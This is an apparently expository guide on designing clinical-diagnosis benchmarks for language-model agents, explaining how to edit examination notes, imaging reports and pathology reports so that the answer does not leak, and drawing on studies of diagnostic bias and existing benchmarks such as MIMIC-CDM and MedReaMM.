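Spelling out a named sign is safer than expanding "consistent with aortic stenosis". A named sign refers to a defined manoeuvre with a defined result, so spelling it out adds little that the examiner didn't claim, whereas "aortic stenosis" doesn't specify which sounds the examiner heard. Some examiners use the names loosely and may write "positive Murphy's" for any tenderness under the right ribs, so the original wording should stay in the case file for reviewers. The new text should also be as precise as the original. For example,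 replacing "McBurney tenderness" with "tenderness in the right lower abdomen" loses the exact location.

Recognising and naming a feature can be a large part of making a diagnosis. *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000) reports an experiment in which medical students and experts diagnosed patients from photographs that each showed a key feature. Both groups gained about 20% in accuracy when the researchers described the feature in words, although it was clearly visible. Text-based simulations always give the agent this help, however they word the finding.

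Replacing a sign's name with a description of the finding also removes the link between the name and the disease. The effect may be small for a language model that has read the definition of Murphy's sign, and a builder can test this by running the same cases with both wordings. Keeping the names is also defensible, but either choice should apply to every case, including those in which the sign is negative.

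### What examiners record once they suspect a disease

Rewriting assumes that the features in the note are accurate even if the conclusion goes too far. But experimental evidence suggests that what doctors suspect may affect which features they see.

LeBlanc (2000), in *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, showed 20 medical students at McMaster University in Canada eight photographs of patients' heads and shoulders, each a classic example of a disease. Each photograph came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was correct for half the photographs and plausible but wrong for the rest. The students listed every clinically important feature they could see. Two experienced internists had agreed in advance which features of the correct disease each photograph showed, and which features of the wrong disease a student might mistakenly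 report. LeBlanc then repeated the experiment with 20 residents in family medicine.

| Features reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Students: features of the correct disease | 49% | 35% |
| Students: features of the wrong disease | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Residents: features of the correct disease | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Residents: features of the wrong disease | 8.4% | 23.8% |

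A wrong suggestion made both students and residents miss features that were present and report some that were absent. Some students described a man's tanned skin as jaundice, a yellowing caused by liver disease, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. Others reported the "moon-shaped face" of Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder, in a boy whose glands were swollen by mumps. The residents' extra training made no significant difference.

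In further experiments, LeBlanc found that the credibility of a suggested diagnosis had only a small effect on the features participants reported, compared with the effect of suggesting one at all. Suggesting a competing diagnosis afterwards did not lead participants to reinterpret what they had seen. So even a passing suspicion could influence a real note, and the examiner might not correct it after changing their mind.

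Similar effects occur with other kinds of evidence. LeBlanc describes an experiment by Hatala, Norman and Brooks in which a misleading history led students, residents and cardiologists to list more ECG features of the wrong disease. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) found that fictitious histories changed how radiologists rated both the features and the diagnosis on difficult X-ray films. *Believing is seeing* (Leblanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) is a published counterpart to LeBlanc's results.

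Studies of heart examinations are more reassuring about the findings themselves. In the mannequin experiment, Sibbald and Cavalcanti's residents reported about 12 findings each, and the share that was correct did not differ significantly between the groups, even though diagnostic accuracy ranged from 2% to 75%. *Role of clinical context in residents’ physical examination diagnostic accuracy* (Sibbald, Panisko and Cavalcanti, 2011) compared residents who received a suggestive history with residents who received none. Among the 159 residents, the history raised diagnostic accuracy from 74% to 90% but was not associated with better identification of the physical findings.

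The diagnosis that examiners suspect beforehand affects the one they give after listening. In *Influence of predicting the diagnosis from history on the accuracy*, Shikino, Ikusaka and colleagues (2015) asked 102 Japanese medical students to guess the diagnosis from a history and then listen to a simulated murmur. Students made the right diagnosis in 87.2% of examinations after a correct guess, compared with 29.9% after a wrong guess and 54.4% without a history. The researchers found no relationship between a student's accuracy without a history and the number of correct guesses, so better listening skill among those who guessed correctly probably doesn't explain the difference.

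The two sets of results are compatible. LeBlanc counted features that the wrong disease would have produced. Sibbald and Cavalcanti compared the overall share of correct findings, which could stay the same even if the type of error changed. A photograph may also leave more room for interpretation than a mannequin built to play a specific murmur.

On this evidence, the features in a note are probably more reliable than its conclusion, which supports releasing the features without the conclusion. However, the features are still biased by what the doctor suspected, and rewriting cannot remove that bias. For example, a doctor who suspected aortic stenosis may have written "slow-rising pulse" because of that suspicion.

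Many findings will also be wrong for ordinary reasons. Only 58% of the findings that residents reported in Sibbald and Cavalcanti's study were correct. A builder who notices an error because it conflicts with the final diagnosis should not correct it, since the correction would add hindsight to the case. If the error makes the case unsolvable, dropping the case is better.

### Selective recording and the fixed template

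Suspicion also determines which findings an examiner records. For example, the note for a patient with fever might read "no neck stiffness, no discomfort in bright light, no rash". All three findings are negative and none is an interpretation, but a doctor can tell that the author was worried about meningitis, an infection around the brain. If the note also describes the skin of the left shin in detail, the reader can guess that the cause of the fever is there.

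This kind of implicit cue remains even after the builder rewrites every sentence. It is strongest in simulators like MIMIC-CDM, which return the whole examination at once, because the agent can see what the author chose to mention. Releasing one item per request hides most of the pattern.

A fixed examination template goes further. The builder draws up a single list of manoeuvres and uses it for every case in the benchmark. For the heart, it might include:

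- rate and rhythm
- first and second heart sounds
- extra sounds
- murmur between the first and second sounds
- murmur after the second sound
- carotid pulse
- neck veins
- ankle swelling

An agent that asks to examine the heart receives the same eight lines in the same order, whether the patient has a valve disease or appendicitis. Every patient's abdominal examination includes an entry for pressure below the right ribs during a deep breath, so the agent can't infer anything about the gallbladder from the presence of that entry.

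Medical education has long had a similar principle. *Educational obstacles to learning* (1981) describes how physicians in training learn to make an extensive set of standard observations before attempting a hypothesis. Its example is the problem-oriented medical record, which calls for a complete set of data before any assessment.

Experimental evidence also supports asking about each feature directly. In a study that LeBlanc summarises, students who had the correct diagnosis in mind listed 20% more of the visible features than students told to avoid any diagnosis. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked students to rate how likely specific features were to be present. A template similarly prompts the examiner to check for specific features, so the examiner may notice one without first suspecting the disease.

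Old records are difficult to adapt because the note doesn't cover every line of the template. Marking the missing lines "not recorded" is accurate, but if most lines are marked this way, the few completed ones again show what the doctor was looking for. Marking them "normal" makes the template look complete, but relies on the unsafe assumption that a doctor would have mentioned anything abnormal. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis*, state that clinicians routinely report fewer features than they later agree are present.

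A reasonable compromise is to write "normal" only where a general statement in the note covers the finding, as "heart sounds normal" covers extra sounds. Other gaps remain "not recorded", and the simulator releases one line at a time. The builder can also count the completed lines by diagnosis. If patients with appendicitis have nine abdominal entries on average and everyone else has three, the number of entries still gives away the diagnosis.

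These problems disappear if someone completes the template at the bedside before the test results arrive. This requires collecting new data, so it is mainly practical for teams that write their own cases or work with a hospital. A full template may also distract the agent with minor findings that an experienced doctor would ignore. Real patients have such findings too, but the score then partly reflects how well the agent disregards them.

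### Hearing the sound instead of reading about it

A recording of the murmur would avoid the need to describe it. Nguyen, Patenaude and colleagues (2015), in *Simulation-based multiple-choice test assessment of clinical competence for large groups*, ask how an exam can test auscultation (listening to the body, usually with a stethoscope) "without giving away the auscultation diagnostic by describing it". They solved this by playing the sounds to students in an auditorium.

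The best evidence on how much a written description helps comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which introduced heart sounds in 2007. Holtzman, Swanson and colleagues (2009), in *Use of multimedia on the step 1 and step 2 clinical knowledge*, tested two versions of 94 questions in unscored parts of the exam. In one version, candidates read a description in standard medical terms. In the other, they listened to a simulated chest through headphones and watched a video of the chest and neck veins. The multimedia questions were significantly harder, took longer, and separated strong candidates from weak ones less well.

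A candidate who reads a description of a murmur therefore doesn't have to identify its features by ear, even when the description contains no diagnosis. An agent is likely to do better with written murmurs than it would with the sounds. However, the version with sound may not be the better test of reasoning, given its lower discrimination. Some candidates may know what a late-peaking murmur means but fail to hear one.

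Nguyen and colleagues found further signs that these are separate skills. They tested 859 medical students and residents on 25 sounds, first alone and then in short clinical cases. Scores for identifying isolated sounds distinguished first-year students from everyone else but did not separate the second, third and fourth years. Scores on the clinical cases generally rose with training. For most sounds, recognising the sound in isolation did not predict whether a student could use it in a case.

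A recent Korean study shows that text is not always easier. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Validity evaluation of a mock examination including multimedia-assisted items*, gave 515 nursing students 29 questions in two versions, one with text alone and one with images, audio or video. The averages were almost the same, at 63.4% for multimedia and 64.7% for text, but individual questions differed in both directions:

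| Content of the question | Correct with multimedia | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure ulcer (image) | 48.0% | 69.3% |
| Breath sounds (audio) | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Cough and breath sounds (audio) | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| Reflexes of a newborn (video) | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Position of a fetus (images) | 66.8% | 47.0% |

A picture seems to help when the reader would otherwise have to imagine a spatial arrangement from a description. Text helps when the hard part is recognising what the picture shows, as with the ulcer. The two audio questions give little evidence that sound has a large effect, but one was so easy that almost everyone answered it correctly. Each student also saw both versions in one sitting, which could have made the scores more similar. The American trial is more relevant to heart murmurs.

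Recordings would be hard to add to most current simulations. The discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV don't include recordings of heart sounds, so a builder would have to take them from other patients. Watsjold and colleagues took 11 of their 14 cases from a database of recordings and chose cases with features that a listener could identify by sound alone. Adding such a recording to another patient's record creates the same problem as generating typical features, because it gives the patient a clear example of a murmur that may have been faint or unusual.

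A text-only agent would also need another program to convert the sound into words. The builder would have to choose the level of description again and check that program for errors. Sending the raw sound as a list of numbers would mostly test signal processing, as with the ECG. An agent that accepts images could instead receive a phonocardiogram, a graph of the heart sounds over time, although reading one is a different skill from listening.

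Recordings may still help builders of text-based tests write better descriptions. Clinicians who have seen neither the history nor the diagnosis can listen to a recording and fill in each line of the template. Their text would contain no hindsight, and because they answer the same questions for every patient, it would not reflect anyone's suspicions about a particular patient.

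## Preparing imaging reports

*Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* describes two steps in a radiologist's work on a scan. The radiologist identifies what the images show, then combines this with the clinical context to reach a conclusion. Most reports separate the two, describing the images in the *findings section* and giving the conclusion in the *impression section*. A builder can therefore remove much of the interpretation by deleting the impression section, which is impossible with an examination note. However, conclusions also appear under other headings, and a plain description of a scan can be enough to identify the disease.

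### What each part can reveal

The table assumes that the benchmark tests diagnosis. The examples are invented.

| Part of the report | Example | What it can reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination name | "CT abdomen, appendicitis protocol" | The disease the doctors suspected | Release a plain name, such as "CT of the abdomen" |
| Indication | "Right lower abdominal pain, rule out appendicitis" | The ordering physician's hypothesis | Withhold |
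| Comparison | "CT from March, before removal of colon cancer" | Earlier diagnoses and treatment | Edit; mention an earlier scan only if the agent could know about it |
| Technique | "Extra images through the known kidney mass" | Steps added because of a suspected disease | Edit; keep only what limits the images, such as "no contrast given" |
| Findings | "Dilated appendix, consistent with appendicitis" | Observations, sometimes mixed with conclusions | Edit sentence by sentence |
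| Impression | "Acute appendicitis" | The diagnosis | Withhold |
| Addendum | "Surgery confirmed a perforated appendix" | The outcome | Withhold, except for corrections to the findings |

The indication is easy to overlook because the ordering physician writes it before anyone has read the scan. It often reflects what was known when the patient arrived, but it also contains the physician's suspicion. In a simulation the agent orders the scan, so the agent should supply the reason for it. If the indication includes a fact the patient could have reported on arrival, such as a fall from a ladder, the builder can move that fact to the history.

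An indication can be informative without naming a disease. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, trained programs to predict five abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs, in 15,000 chest X-ray examinations. They scored the programs by AUROC, which measures how well a program ranks examinations with an abnormality above those without it (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). A program given only the indication scored 0.749, and one given only two X-ray images scored 0.694. Only seven of the 1,349 indications in the test set named a target abnormality, and deleting the names made almost no difference. As Shahid and Iqbal point out, a request to follow up heart failure makes fluid in the chest more likely even if the physician never mentions fluid. The image score is weak evidence of how informative X-rays are, because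 the image software had learned from everyday photographs and received no further training on medical images.

When a simulator matches requests loosely, the name of the examination it returns can reveal what the real doctors suspected. MIMIC-CDM, the benchmark of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, treats an MRCP (a scan of the bile and pancreatic ducts) as a type of MRI. An agent that orders an abdominal MRI may therefore receive an MRCP report and learn that the real doctors were worried about the ducts.

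Radiologists write an addendum after signing a report to correct it or to record a telephone call or a later result. If the addendum corrects a description, for example by changing "left kidney" to "right kidney", the builder should apply the correction to the findings and delete the rest of the addendum. If the correction relies on an operation or a later scan, applying it would add hindsight.

Some reports don't separate findings from impression. Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, excluded 2,912 of 372,716 reports from one San Francisco hospital for this reason, and 124 of 60,049 from another. That is less than 1% at each hospital, but both use structured reporting, and the share may be much higher elsewhere. A program that only deletes the text under "Impression" would leave the conclusions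 in such reports, so a person has to edit these reports or the builder has to drop them.

### How MIMIC-CDM removed the diagnosis

The patients in MIMIC-CDM came to the emergency department with one of four diseases: 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon). Hager and colleagues found these patients through billing codes, then checked each discharge summary by hand. They kept only patients whose first listed diagnosis was one of the four diseases and excluded anyone who had two of them.

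They then removed the diagnosis in three steps. First, they dropped every patient whose history of present illness mentioned the disease. Most of these patients had already been diagnosed when they transferred from another hospital, so their records also lacked the first test results. Second, they split each radiology report into sections and kept only the findings, because the radiologist's conclusions "would have made the task trivial". Third, they replaced any remaining mention of the main diagnosis with "___", the mark that MIMIC-IV uses for deleted names and ages. This placeholder can still be a cue, because it shows where a diagnosis used to be.

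The result includes 5,959 radiology reports, among them 1,836 abdominal CT scans and 1,325 abdominal ultrasounds. When the agent requests a scan, the simulator returns the earliest report that matches the type of scan and body region. If the agent repeats the request, the simulator returns the next matching report. This is sensible for a patient whose condition is changing, but a second CT may date from after an operation and describe a surgical drain or a missing appendix. A builder who copies this design should use only reports from before treatment started.

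These steps remove the name of the disease but not the evidence for it. Hager and colleagues found that 791 of 957 radiology reports (82.7%) for patients with appendicitis directly describe the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. They suggest this is why all three models they tested on the full task did best on appendicitis, scoring between 74.6% and 82.0%. The reports for these patients also tended not to mention other abdominal problems that could mislead a model.

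Removing disease names from imaging text may generally have only a small effect. Shahid and Iqbal also tested a program that used the findings and impression together. Its AUROC was 0.979, and it fell only to 0.973 after they deleted the names of the five abnormalities, their synonyms and some descriptive phrases. These figures need caution because software generated the correct answers from the same reports. They measure how well a program can recover what the radiologist wrote, which is relevant to leaks but does not measure diagnostic skill. Some of the five targets, such as an enlarged heart, are also findings rather than diseases, so almost any accurate description would reveal them.

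The model scores in the MIMIC-CDM study are out of date. All the models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and they could read only about 2,400 words at a time. Given all of a patient's information at once, the three general models averaged between 58.8% and 67.8%. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5 and 90.1% for DeepSeek-V4 on that version of the benchmark. Its scoring may differ from the original study's, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

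Nobody knows how much of these higher scores depends on sentences that describe an enlarged appendix.

The findings contain enough information for a doctor to diagnose most of the patients. Four physicians diagnosed 80 of the same patients from the same text, without the radiologists' conclusions. Three residents in Germany averaged 87.5% accuracy, and a senior physician in the United States scored 92.5%.

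### One appendicitis report in three versions

This invented report is typical of what a hospital database might contain:

The patient had a standard-protocol CT of the abdomen and pelvis with intravenous contrast to evaluate for appendicitis after right lower abdominal pain and fever. There was no previous imaging for comparison. The appendix is dilated to 12 mm, with a wall thickened to 4 mm and periappendiceal fat stranding, consistent with acute appendicitis. There is a 6 mm appendicolith at the base, but no abscess or free air. The liver, gallbladder, pancreas, kidneys and colon are normal. The impression is acute appendicitis without perforation. An addendum records a discussion with the surgical team at 14:10.

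The disease appears by name in the indication, the findings and the impression. The addendum records a phone call to the surgeon, which is an implicit cue that the scan is abnormal, because radiologists don't usually phone surgeons about normal scans.

The second version keeps only the findings:

> Appendix dilated to 12 mm, wall thickened to 4 mm, periappendiceal fat stranding, consistent with acute appendicitis. 6 mm appendicolith at the base. No abscess or free air. Liver, gallbladder, pancreas, kidneys and colon normal.

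The findings section still names the disease because the radiologist put a conclusion there. Masking the name would leave "consistent with acute ___", and a reader who has just learned that the appendix is dilated can easily fill in the blank.

The third version gives measurements and locations where the radiologist recorded them:

> The appendix is 12 mm in outer diameter, with a wall 4 mm thick. There are streaks in the fat around it. A 6 mm calcified object is inside it, at the end that joins the bowel. There is no walled-off fluid collection and no gas outside the bowel. The liver, gallbladder, pancreas, kidneys and colon are normal.

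The agent now has to know that a normal appendix is usually no more than about 6 mm wide and that streaky fat is a sign of inflammation. It should also consider a tumour of the appendix, or inflammation that has spread from the bowel next to it. A capable language model will probably make this inference easily, as with the rewritten murmur.

The imaging report should keep the name of the organ. Replacing "appendix" with "a blind-ended tube in the right lower abdomen" could make the case harder, but no radiologist would write this, and the agent would be solving a riddle about anatomy.

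The third version also makes the appendix stand out as the only organ with measurements, because radiologists mostly measure what looks abnormal. Without the images, the builder can't measure the others. The builder could instead describe features in every report, for example "appendix wider than normal, with a thickened wall". The agent then no longer has to judge the measurements, but the descriptions of normal and abnormal organs look more alike. For a benchmark built only from reports, this is probably the better compromise.

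The same editing leaves more work for the agent in other diseases. An ultrasound report for a patient with cholecystitis might describe gallstones and a thick gallbladder wall, but many people have gallstones without any inflammation, and heart or liver disease can thicken the wall. The agent has to combine the scan with the fever, the pain and the blood tests. In the study by Hager and colleagues, Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, gave only "gallstones" as the diagnosis for most cholecystitis patients. Builders should therefore publish scores for each disease, because an average would mix cases where the agent has to work out the diagnosis with cases where the scan report almost gives it away.

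### Stripping captions in MedReaMM

A simulation that supplies the images doesn't need to describe them, but published images usually come with captions, and captions in medical journals describe what the reader should see. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 625 difficult cases from journals and teaching databases, with an average of 2.79 images per case. The model being tested receives the patient's record and the images, and lists its ten most likely diagnoses.

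Wei and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite every caption. They told it to keep details such as the type of scan, the body region, the viewing plane, and the stain and magnification of a microscope slide. They also told it to delete diagnostic statements and any explanation of what an arrow or asterisk marks.

The instructions also let GPT-5 keep "quantitative values or classifications", with "Grade 2" and "Stage III" among the examples. Doctors use these terms mostly for cancer, so a caption could follow the instructions and still reveal that the patient has a tumour. The body region can also be a cue. In one published case, a woman with repeated pneumonia was diagnosed with pulmonary sequestration, a piece of lung tissue with no normal connection to the airways. Her CT captions specify the "posterior segment of the left lower lobe", where the abnormal tissue was. If the caption had been only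 "chest CT", the model would have had to find the location itself.

Three medical students then compared each case with its source, looking for three kinds of leak:

- the main diagnosis in the record or a caption
- a caption that described findings or interpreted them
- an image that showed something from after the diagnosis, such as the patient's recovery

If at least two of the students found a leak in the text, the team removed the whole case, because it did not consider them qualified to rewrite medical records. It cropped or deleted images that showed later events. The review took about 45 days and reduced 1,527 cases to 1,193. The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but they still often disagreed about what counted as a leak.

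The check for interpretation covered only the captions. In the patient's record, the students looked for the main diagnosis by name. The software that extracted the record had instructions to include imaging findings and biopsy results from before treatment. A sentence such as "CT showed an infected cavity" could therefore have passed the review if the final diagnosis was a specific infection.

In the last step, two senior physicians checked that each case matched its source and that the remaining information was enough to support the diagnosis. The team removed every case that either physician rejected, which left 625 of the 1,193. Few benchmarks include a check like this, but without it a model would have lost points on cases that nobody could solve from the material provided.

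The physicians knew the diagnosis and had the original article, though, so they may have judged some cases solvable only because they knew the answer. A stricter check would ask a physician to diagnose each case before seeing the answer. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that subtle cues may remain in the narrative and the selection of images.

### Written findings compared with images

Wei and colleagues could have used MedReaMM to compare images directly with the original, detailed captions, but they did not. They tested combinations of the record, the images and the stripped captions. Models did best with all three, and did worse with captions from other patients than with no captions. The detailed captions were used only in a small comparison with three gastroenterologists, where both the doctors and the models received them. GPT-4.1 answered 47.8% of the 46 questions correctly and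 the doctors averaged 10.9%, but no model answered the same questions without the detailed captions, so the result does not show how much the captions helped.

Yao and colleagues measured how expert text affected models' accuracy on their teaching cases, which come from Eurorad, a European online collection. They first gave four models the clinical history and the images, then added a summary of the images written by the radiologists who had published the case. Accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points. The reported gain for GPT-5 implies a rise from about 46% to about 88%.

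Accuracy fell when the models used summaries they had written themselves, with GPT-5 losing 7.0 to 9.5 points. Two medical experts reviewed the models' reasoning in 50 cases and found that 77% of the incorrect steps involved a misread image. These results suggest that reading the scan is the hardest part of such cases for a model, and that a written findings section removes the need to do it.

Some of the gain may come from expert summaries that give away the diagnosis. Yao and colleagues call these summaries "diagnosis-oriented", and they searched for leaked diagnoses in the clinical history, which every model received, but not in the summaries. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* describes a study that used the same collection and found the correct diagnosis in the history or imaging findings of a significant proportion of cases. The increase of 40 to 50 points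 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the value of having an expert read the images.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides similar evidence from hospital patients. The models received the scans, but the radiology reports were mistakenly supplied at a resolution too low for anyone to read. When the test was repeated with readable reports, most of the models scored higher. A model that has the images may therefore still rely on the radiologist's text, so a builder who wants to test image reading has to remove the report.

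Replacing the report with images changes what the test measures, because an agent that misreads a scan may still be good at deciding what a correctly described one means. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared radiologists with five leading models, including GPT-5, on images from 50 difficult cases. The radiologists outperformed the models on CT, MRI and X-rays, though newer models may do better.

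A model may not use the images it is given. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a test of seven models on single images, describes the models as reliant on the clinical context. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a control that received only text scored 83.8% on a set of 80 chest X-rays, while the majority answer of three human readers scored 76.3%. The correct answer to every question in this set was "yes", so a program could score 100% by always answering "yes", and one model did score 100%. A test of image reading needs cases in which the abnormality is absent, as well as a run without the images.

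### The case for showing the conclusion

The main objection to hiding the impression is that real doctors can read it. Serapio and colleagues describe it as the part of the report that most influences the treating physician's decisions. A ward doctor seldom has to work out a diagnosis from a radiologist's list of measurements, so a benchmark that hides the impression tests an unusual skill. An agent might do badly on it and still be useful in a hospital where radiologists report every scan. In ClinDEF, Tang and colleagues exempted radiology impressions from their count of leaks.

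Hiding the impression can also remove legitimate evidence. The radiologist may know from the overall appearance of the images that one explanation is much more likely than another, even if the findings section doesn't make this clear. Radiologists write the findings assuming the reader will also see the impression.

On the other hand, an agent that receives the impression can copy it. The impression may also reflect what the physician who ordered the scan suspected, in which case the agent receives two doctors' reasoning. Serapio and colleagues call the section subjective and variable, and it can be wrong. A useful agent should notice when the impression doesn't fit the findings, but a benchmark that rewards copying gives it no incentive to check.

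Removing the impression probably loses little information for most reports. Serapio and colleagues trained a language model to write the impression from the rest of the report, without the images. Five radiologists rated its impressions 3.56 out of 4 for clinical accuracy on average, compared with 3.75 for those by the original radiologists. Although the model also had the clinical history from the report and the raters did not see the scans, the result suggests that a reader can usually reach a similar conclusion from the other sections, as the four physicians did with the MIMIC-CDM cases.

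Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tests. The builder should decide what the score is meant to measure and release the parts of the report that fit that purpose.

| What the benchmark tests | What the agent receives | What to publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | The full report, including the impression | How well the agent chose its tests; a warning that its diagnoses may be copied |
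| Treatment and other management | The full report, including the impression | A statement that the radiologist's diagnosis was available |
| Diagnosis from written evidence | Edited findings without the impression | The level of wording, and how many reports the builder edited or dropped |
| Image reading | The images with neutral captions and no report | The score of the same model without the images |

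Showing the impression can make a test of treatment fairer. Hager and colleagues scored a model's treatment only if its diagnosis was correct. Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 603 of the 808 patients who had their appendix removed, so the other 205 did not count towards its score for recommending the operation. With the impression available, nearly all the patients could have counted, and the score would have depended less on which patients were easy for the model to diagnose.

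A benchmark that tests a whole consultation can release the report in two stages. The agent first receives the edited findings and commits to a diagnosis, which the simulator records. The agent then receives the impression and goes on to treatment. This order is artificial, but it lets the benchmark score diagnosis and management separately, and it shows whether the agent revises its diagnosis when the radiologist disagrees.

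## Withholding pathology results and discharge sections

A builder can edit most imaging reports down to what the radiologist saw. Editing helps less with a biopsy result or the last pages of a discharge summary, because their purpose is often to state the diagnosis. The builder has to decide whether the agent receives these texts at all and, if so, after what kind of request and at what point in the case.

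### Three release rules

The builder first has to choose which decision the case tests, for example the diagnosis at the end of the emergency visit or after a week of investigation. Each remaining part of the record then falls under one of three rules.

| When to release | Parts of the record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Discharge diagnosis, hospital course, billing codes, discharge medication, procedures performed because of the diagnosis | They exist because someone had already settled on a diagnosis |
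| Only on an exact and justified order | Biopsy, culture, genetic test | The result can settle the diagnosis, so the agent should first have a reason to look for it |
| On ordinary request | Everything documented before the decision being tested, such as the history, regular medication, examination, routine blood tests and imaging findings | The treating doctor had this information when making the same decision |

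Some of the text to withhold gives away the diagnosis without naming it. "Laparoscopic appendectomy" leaves little doubt about what the patient had, and a discharge prescription for insulin is nearly as clear. Discharge summaries also repeat the diagnosis in less obvious places, such as the letter to the patient and the list of follow-up appointments. MIMIC-IV summaries usually list major procedures between the chief complaint and the history of present illness, so a program that keeps everything above the hospital course will include the operation.

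The builder has to classify each procedure as a test or a treatment. The agent can order tests, such as a lumbar puncture, but the simulator should never mention treatments, such as removing an appendix. Exploratory surgery can be both, because surgeons may open the abdomen to find the source of the pain and then remove what they find. In that case, the builder can store what the surgeons saw as a result that the agent may order, and withhold the name of the operation.

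An exact order names the test and the site, such as "biopsy of the left temporal artery" rather than "any biopsies". A justified order also gives a condition that the test could detect. The simulator should accept a sensible reason even when it is wrong for this patient, because the agent could infer from a refusal that it should suspect something else. The simulator should also ask for the reason before checking whether the record contains the test. If it asks only when a result exists, the agent can infer from the question that the real doctors ordered the biopsy.

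A decisive result doesn't always need this protection. A pregnancy test can be decisive, but hospitals routinely run one on women of childbearing age with abdominal pain, so an ordinary request is enough. Doctors seldom take a biopsy or order a genetic test without particular diseases in mind. Blood cultures fall in between, and fever is enough reason to order them.

The hardest borderline case is a known chronic disease in the medical history. For example, a man with Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, may arrive with abdominal pain and turn out to have a kidney stone. The simulator should disclose the Crohn's disease, because his doctors knew about it and had to consider it. But if the final diagnosis is a flare of Crohn's disease, disclosing it gives away the answer. Hiding it would be unrealistic, because a patient who has had the disease for ten years would know about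 it. The builder can instead drop the case or change the question, such as by asking what triggered the flare.

Other borderline items depend on when the information first existed:

- **Regular medication.** Release what the patient took before arrival, even if it suggests a disease. Withhold drugs that the hospital started, unless the agent prescribes them.
- **A suspicion from the family doctor.** Release it if it appears in a referral letter or the triage note. The agent is then giving a second opinion, and the builder should label the case accordingly.
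- **A biopsy from another hospital.** If the result was already known on arrival, the case no longer tests that diagnosis. Drop it, or use it to test treatment.
- **Response to treatment.** Withhold it until after the decision. "Headache gone a day after the first steroid tablet" is evidence that nobody had at the start.

### The parts of a pathology report

Giant cell arteritis is an inflammation of the arteries that mainly affects people over 50. It can cause headache, jaw pain during chewing and sudden blindness. To confirm the diagnosis, a surgeon removes a short piece of the temporal artery, which runs under the skin of the temple, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The examples below come from an invented report.

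| Part of the report | Example | What it can reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical information | "Headache, on prednisone, rule out giant cell arteritis" | The ordering doctor's suspicion, and treatment already started | Withhold |
| Specimen | "Left temporal artery, biopsy" | Little, if the agent ordered this biopsy | Release |
| Gross description | "Tan tubular segment, 1.8 cm long" | Whether the sample was large enough | Release |
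| Microscopic description | "Lymphocytes and macrophages throughout the wall, with multinucleated giant cells" | The observations behind the diagnosis | Release if the case tests interpretation; edit any conclusions |
| Stains | "Elastic stain: inner elastic layer broken in several places" | The result, and what the pathologist wanted to check | Release the result |
| Diagnosis line | "Giant cell arteritis" | The diagnosis | Withhold, unless the case allows the whole report |
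| Comment | "Supports the clinical impression; eye clinic informed" | The diagnosis, its certainty and its consequences | Withhold, except for limits of the sample |

Stains are an easily overlooked cue. Pathologists choose many of them to test a hypothesis, so an agent that reads "stain for tuberculosis bacteria negative" can infer that the tissue looked enough like tuberculosis for someone to check. If the records allow it, the builder can report the same stains for every biopsy of the same type. Otherwise, the simulator can release a special stain's result only when the agent asks for it.

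A microscopic description can also give away the diagnosis. The phrase "malignant glands" reveals that the patient has cancer, whereas "irregular glands with large, dark nuclei growing around a nerve" leaves that judgement to the agent. The builder can use the same scale as for the electrocardiogram, but will need a pathologist's help.

Many records don't contain enough text to edit. Pathologists often omit the microscopic description in routine cases, and a discharge summary may say only "biopsy positive for giant cell arteritis". The builder then has to either release the conclusion or end the case before the biopsy. Generating a microscopic description from the diagnosis would be circular, just as generating a murmur from it would be.

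### One temporal artery biopsy in three versions

A 74-year-old woman has had a new headache for three weeks, her jaw hurts when she chews, and she briefly lost vision in one eye. A blood test shows marked inflammation. Her doctors suspect giant cell arteritis, which can cause permanent blindness if untreated, so they start prednisone, a steroid, on the day she arrives. A surgeon takes a biopsy on day 3, and the pathologist's report arrives on day 6.

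If the simulator releases the whole report, the agent can copy the diagnosis "giant cell arteritis" from it. Releasing the whole report is suitable for testing which investigations the agent chooses, or how it manages the patient after diagnosis, such as how long it continues the steroid and how it protects the patient's bones. In both cases, the agent's final diagnosis is not evidence of diagnostic skill.

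The simulator could instead release only the microscopic description, which suits a test of whether the agent can interpret tissue findings that someone else has described. For this patient, that does little to hide the diagnosis, because the description mentions giant cells and the disease is named after them. The agent has more to interpret when the artery is inflamed but contains no giant cells, or when it shows only scarring, which could come from healed inflammation or from age.

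If the case ends before day 6, the agent has to decide from the history, the examination and the blood tests. Her doctors faced the same decision, since they had to start treatment without the biopsy. This version is the best test of diagnosis under uncertainty and a sensible default for most benchmarks.

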